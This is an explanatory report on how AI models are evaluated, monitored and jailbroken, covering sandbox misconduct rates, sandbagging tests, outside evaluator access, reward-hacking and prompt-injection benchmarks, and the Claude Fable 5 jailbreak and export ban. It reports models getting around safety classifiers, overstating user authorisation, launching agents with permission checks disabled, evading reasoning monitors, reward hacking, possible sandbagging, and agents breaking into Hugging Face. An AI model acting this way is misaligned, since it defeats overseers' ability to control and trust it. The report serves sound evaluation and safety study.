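| Model | Misconduct in the sandbox test | Audit transcripts in which suspicion shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Misconduct fell by more than four fifths between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while suspicion barely changed. Suspicion then rose by seven points in Mythos 5.2, but misconduct hardly fell any further. If suspicion explained the improvement, misconduct should have fallen most when suspicion rose most.

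A short calculation points the same way. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised the sandbox test in a share q of the scenarios and always behaved well in those. All its misconduct would then come from the remaining scenarios, where the rate would be

3.1% / (1 − q)

If q is 43%, this gives 5.4%, still far below 21%. To conceal a rate of 21%, the model would have had to recognise the test in 85% of the scenarios.

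This isn't conclusive, because the 43% comes from the audit and the share in the sandbox could be much higher. A task that a model can finish only by escaping could easily make it suspicious. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing separate misconduct rates for runs where the model was suspicious and runs where it wasn't, along with the results when it suppresses the suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, because it may treat attacking a simulated target as harmless. If Astra detected that AISI's targets were simulated, the institute's result could overstate what the model would do to real ones. However, the model could still attack real targets if it mistook them for simulated ones.

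### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises it is in a capability test might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. To test for this, they may give a model a short exam and let it find a note in which its developers say they will train the ability out of it if it scores too well. If the model scores lower with the note than without it, it has probably underperformed on purpose. This shows how the model responds to one incentive, but not whether it held back in an earlier test without the note.

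Conflicting results can also raise suspicion that a model is underperforming on tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's tests of advanced biology, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set and slightly better on a harder one. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts considered the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and reduced its effort.

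That is possible, but his evidence is weak. Sequitur's evaluation was also a test, and the model did well on it. The evaluators may have measured different skills. To establish sandbagging, someone would need to show that the same model does better on the same tasks when it has less reason to suspect a test.

### Checks that don't rely on staged tests

Anthropic says it doesn't rely on staged tests alone to address the problem of suspicion. According to Help Net Security, it also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of the model's work inside the company, external testing and interpretability.

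Transcripts from real use are valuable because they show how the model behaves while doing real work. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring detected it getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term deception.

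The same model misbehaved in 21% of the sandbox scenarios. The rate from monitoring is lower partly because it is counted differently, as one long task can contain many completions, and partly because real work offers fewer temptations to misbehave. But it also includes only the misconduct that Anthropic's monitoring recognised.

Monitoring during training covers a huge number of tasks that nobody designed to test behaviour, although a model could learn to recognise training as well. Interpretability can reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model never states it. A judge still has to decide what the internal signals mean, and the figures for Mythos 5.2 show that finding suspicion is easier than measuring its effect.

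Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also becoming easier to evade. Mowshowitz notes, citing OpenAI's card, that GPT-6.2 Astra evades them better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

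Both companies acknowledge the limits of their tests. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, suggests measuring how well a model could deceive an audit and using that to decide how much to trust a clean audit. The relevant abilities include recognising tests, working covertly and knowing what a monitor looks for. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on a related ability, deliberately taking an action only very rarely. A model that limited its misconduct to one task in 10,000 would have about an 84% chance of getting through 1,800 scenarios without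 a failure.

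## Outside examiners and the access they get

Developers run most of these tests on their own models and decide how much of the results to publish. Outside examiners can check a developer's claims, but which ones depends on what the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

| Access | Claims an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The safeguards stop attacks by users | What the model could do without safeguards, and any unreleased models |
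| An early version | The developer has found the serious flaws before release | Changes made after the test |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | How the model behaves in the company's own work |
| Internal records | The evidence supports the developer's published conclusions | Records that the developer withholds |
| Staff and code on site | Monitoring and other internal controls work as described | Anything outside the agreed scope |

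Anyone with an account can test a public product, but terms of use often forbid attempts to get past the safeguards. A tester who tries anyway may lose the account or face a lawsuit. Some researchers therefore want a legal safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find.

Models that anyone can download are easier to examine. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has evaluated several Chinese models without their developers' involvement, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A tester can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards without asking anyone, by retraining it to stop refusing requests.

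A tester given an early version may describe a model that nobody else will use. Mowshowitz points out that METR tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. METR's assessment also relied partly on results that Anthropic reported to it, such as the model's success on a private set of research tasks.

An early version may also still have its safeguards, in which case its refusals hide what it can do. Google once gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro already trained to be safe and didn't let them retrain it, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

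Outside examiners need internal records to answer some questions. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against the companies' intentions. Outsiders can't observe those agents through a public product. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

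An examiner working on site can attack the company's internal controls directly. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that the same attack would be very hard for current models, which do much of their planning in writing.

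### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. Their findings may not describe the current system, because they assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot.

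OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with access to code can find weaknesses that a company has missed. Readers can learn little from it about how strong OpenAI's monitoring is now, because they do not know how serious some of the weaknesses were or whether the fixes work.

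In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had only two days on site at first, but were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

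### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had much more time for its next large investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, about 15 staff interviews and data on computing power. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

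METR published its results on 5 November. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This figure measures the acceleration from all causes, not just the effect of AI on research. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

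In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because the employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index has weaknesses too. It may overstate real progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

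Access to unreleased models changed METR's result. Its figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and METR says this is because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that ability had jumped once rather than that the pace had changed lastingly.

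Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and that its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let lawmakers check it without giving it to competitors.

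METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It needed this non-public material to conclude that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Two readings of the same threshold

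Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, whose card reached a more reassuring conclusion. Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not meet its threshold of doubling the pace of its AI research. The card estimates a speedup of 1.88 times, which is close to METR's estimate but has a narrower interval.

In Anthropic's favour, both estimates are below two, and AI isn't the only cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's figure also includes an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2.

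Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling when its own interval extends well above two. At the top of METR's interval, AI's 80% share would give a factor of about 2.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz is right that the data don't justify much confidence that AI hasn't doubled the pace, though they don't show that it has.

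Anthropic's policy also applies if the company expects such an acceleration but hasn't yet observed one. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the document it had filed for its planned sale of shares to report that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This settled whether the threshold applied, but not whether the model card had been right about Mythos 5.2.

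### Government testers

Government institutes test models under agreements with the developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas relevant to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

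CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the team thought the product's other protections made these flaws harmless, and a team with only a few days might have stopped there. After further analysis, it found an attack that succeeded about half the time.

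This account comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to choose examples in which the problem was fixed. Government testers can also publish less flattering results, as AISI did with its simulation of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. But a voluntary agreement doesn't let an institute demand a model that a developer doesn't want to submit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It encourages developers to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI now cites the accord as a reason for its own programme of outside assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

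### Money, leaks and retaliation

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. The access matters more than the money because an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may not be invited back, and it can't do this work without access. METR has nevertheless published criticism of companies it depends on, including its finding about Anthropic's August report.

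Donations may not be enough to pay for many more assessments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If developers pay evaluators, the evaluators will have a reason to please them. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment.

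Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, which is reasonable because the same few organisations work with several rival companies. This worry explains why OpenAI kept the researchers' devices on its premises. A company with a right to redact can use it to protect trade secrets, but it can also use it to hide embarrassing findings, and outsiders can't tell which it has done.

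Employees who talk to evaluators take risks as well. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. A safe harbour that covered only outside testers would not protect these employees.

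### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". In October, METR described what this might mean for experiments on unreleased models. Ideally, evaluators would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

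McCandlish says that METR's study of research speed began well before Anthropic's pledge and is separate from it, so the study doesn't count towards fulfilling it. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms, as Mowshowitz sets them out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
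| METR | Look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the clearest right to publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

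Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company decides much of what the assessors may investigate.

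The critics are right about the promise, because an employee can usually talk to colleagues without having each of them approved. The assessments could still be useful. METR may set its own priorities within the training run. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, covering how test results affect release decisions. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

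## Testing after release

Outside testers usually work to a deadline, and some now get only days with a model before its release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). After release, anyone with an account can attack the model for as long as they like. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

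Attack methods also improve. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an example. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts on its newest defences, over more than 1,700 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. A month later, AISI developed a method that refines an attack using only a model's outputs. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS thinks the new method made jailbreaks easier to find, though it doesn't say whether AISI used it on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's result was good evidence about the attacks known in January, but its testers couldn't have tried AISI's later method.

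A product can also become more dangerous while its model stays the same. In *Explained*, Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. Jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools may produce nothing worse than offensive text, but the same jailbreak could expose customer records if the company later connects the chatbot to them.

### Retests after each change

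Developers can catch some of these problems by repeating their tests whenever they change the product. Outsiders find this harder, because a company can change the safeguards on a live model without changing the model's name.

Claude Fable 5 went through several such changes. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that pass suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. From 11 June, the service marked each handover and sent a machine-readable code to customers' software, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier, which now flags far fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

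Safeguards can greatly affect test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The lower score mainly measures how the classifier handles science questions. Someone who repeated the test after Anthropic loosened the biology classifier might report a big improvement even though the model itself had not changed. Testers should therefore record the date and the safeguards in force as well as the model's name.

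### Monitoring and stored conversations

A provider can also look for failures in real traffic. Classifiers check requests as they arrive, and later reviews look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists both among the model's defences. A later review can catch someone who splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent.

Reading a random sample of conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it will often miss rare ones. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant has 20,000 conversations a month and the staff read 200 of them, or 1%. If a fraudster uses a new trick in 50 conversations, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the staff read 1,000 conversations, the chance falls to about 8%. Software could search all 20,000, but it would mostly find tricks that resemble known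 ones.

Later reviews are possible only if the provider has kept the conversations. If the shop deletes them after 30 days and discovers after 60 that a product review contained a planted link, it can remove the link, but it can't tell which customers received it or warn them. Keeping conversations longer would solve this problem, but they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal.

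### Gray Swan's public tracker

Customers rarely see what a provider's monitoring finds, so they need other ways to compare models already on the market. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. According to a Gray Swan press release (2026), it developed 12 of them with the chip maker Nvidia, which cover areas such as data protection, bias and cybersecurity. The others include tests of prompt injection, help with chemical and biological weapons, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it.

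The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. The gap between these three models and the other two is far too large to come from one scenario.

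The tracker measures prompt injection by how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. It was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rates for a single attack would be much lower. If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean that about one attack in six succeeds, and a rate of 2.3% would mean about one in 650.

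The results also show that a company's models can be strong on one test and weak on another. Google made the best models on prompt injection and one of the worst on reward hacking, although these were different models. Models that anyone can download were generally easier to manipulate. This matters most to companies that run them on their own computers, because no provider filters their traffic. In the tests on chemical and biological weapons, the models' protections became less reliable when an attacker kept trying.

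Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also does private evaluations for AI developers, and its *Latest News* says that leading AI labs helped offer the prizes in its $300,000 contest in October 2026. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone, and Nvidia's model did very badly despite the partnership. Still, an OpenAI model came first on reward hacking, and although anyone can examine and cite the results, outsiders can't fully repeat the tests because Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

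### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's problems after release began with a report from one of Anthropic's partners. Like the later 5.2 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from using those abilities.

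In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also gave the classifiers a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier model by deliberately setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless. The margin provides some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may receive only an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give anyway.

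In tests before launch, AISI had within hours developed a jailbreak that got past these safeguards in a single exchange, and within days it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS cites Anthropic's model card for this. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in its July attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. These statements are compatible with AISI's result if its jailbreak worked on only a narrow range of requests, but CNAS doesn't say how broad it was.

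Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic's early data after launch showed no handover to the older model in more than 95% of sessions. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this average means little to people whose work triggers the classifier.

### The ban and the dispute

Within days of the launch, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With the researchers' prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

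Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had offered only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS, writing on 26 June, considered the severity unresolved.

Anthropic's and CNAS's accounts also differ on what happened. Anthropic mentions only Amazon, while CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says only that the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

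Anthropic then examined the report with the government and Amazon. It found the same vulnerabilities with several weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. All eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

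This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report weren't beyond other models. It's weaker evidence about the method itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have used it on the hardest tasks that Fable 5 could do. The comparison also depends on how much help the other models got, which Anthropic doesn't describe. A model has a much easier job if someone points it to the faulty lines of code than if it must search a whole program.

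The phrase "routine defensive work" also fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5 should and shouldn't do. The list allows much of the searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but it includes developing exploits among the high-risk tasks that the classifiers should block. By that standard, the safeguards failed in at least one case, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

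### The return

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the flaw, also sells access to the model. Its cloud business, AWS, welcomed the return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If as many as 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the information that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it.

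The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra protection was worth the inconvenience. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, testers within the Commerce Department, which had issued the ban, thought well of safeguards that the department had considered inadequate. But officials had to decide within days, before anyone had finished comparing Fable 5 with other models. Lifting the ban doesn't show who was right, because it would have made sense whether the finding was minor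 or the new classifier had fixed a serious problem.

CNAS blames the lack of a standing procedure. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before the government decides what to do. The response could range from a simple fix to identity checks or a shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' identities in June, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans.

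Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Two scales for severity

Software companies already rate ordinary vulnerabilities on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem that can never be fully solved needs such a scale, so that organisations know what to deal with first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners, among whom it names Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

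The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find it.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the first criterion, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the points sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

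A jailbreak can become less severe over time because assessors compare the capability it adds with the tools available when they assess it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something valuable. Today every scanner detects it, so finding it scores zero. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4 (Sean Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

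In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a very similar scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, Tom's Hardware reports. Each of its four axes runs from 0 to 3:

| Axis | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Attacks similar to those of the model without safeguards |
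| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automatic attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two axes measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other axes. A jailbreak with no capability gain therefore can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find and use. A company should still deal with it, but through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

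### Scoring the Fable 5 finding

Applying the Forum's scale to Amazon's finding shows what the two sides disagreed about. Neither side has published scores on this scale, so the ones below are estimates:

| Axis | Anthropic's account | Government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

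Anthropic's score of zero for capability gain follows from its claim that weaker models could do the same things. The government's score of 3 is an inference from its decision to bar all foreign nationals from the model, which makes most sense if officials believed the jailbreak gave access to something like Mythos 5's abilities. A more cautious official might have chosen 1 or 2.

The other scores are the same in both columns. The method exposed several vulnerabilities, so it wasn't limited to a single target, but all the reported work was of one general kind. Researchers at several companies got past the safeguards within days, which suggests finding a jailbreak wasn't very hard, though nobody seems to have published this one. The score for ease of deployment is the least certain, since neither side has described how much skill the method takes.

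The two accounts are further apart than their sums suggest. A capability gain of zero keeps the finding at the bottom of the scale even if it scores 3 on everything else, while a gain of 3 sets a floor that keeps the rating high even if the other scores are low. The disagreement therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain. Testers could largely settle it by using Amazon's method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, then counting how many Fable 5 completes. The evidence Anthropic has published so far supports a score near zero, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

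Anthropic also had an interest in the scale. It helped write a draft under which its own incident would rate CJS-0, and it's a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that it contributed to the Forum's version. But CNAS also uses the idea behind the rule. A few days before Fable 5 returned, it proposed four axes of its own, one of which gives a low score to abilities already available elsewhere, though that axis doesn't overrule the others.

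The rule has a more serious drawback. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model, so similar jailbreaks of every other company's models score lower. This is reasonable when deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing new protects few people. But the score would be a misleading measure of how well a company's safeguards work, because it can improve without any change to them.

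Other scales leave out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes one that bases 25% of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on how well the method adapts to other subjects and 30% on the quality of the answers. In its example, a jailbreak gets 1.5 points for working on three of five vendors, 1.05 for working on seven of ten models, 2 for adapting to two of three subjects and 2.4 for answers rated at 80%, for a total of 6.95 out of 10.

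Such a score is a better guide to how widely safeguards fail, but it could rank a jailbreak that reveals well-known facts above one that reveals a new way to attack a power grid.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if people who find jailbreaks can report them. Software companies have for years run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have copied this practice badly. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

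Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's judgement under criteria they can't see. Anthropic's rules forbid participants to disclose even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, the agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to warn that company. Some skilled people may stay away as a result. One Hacker News commenter wrote that OpenAI's biology bounty closely matched their interests, but that the agreement was "a lot to ask".

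Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, since an attacker could use it as soon as it was published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy without a time limit, which protects the company's reputation long after the danger has passed. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping the prompts and harmful answers private.

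Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found nowhere to explain how a jailbreak works and no guarantee of a reply. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

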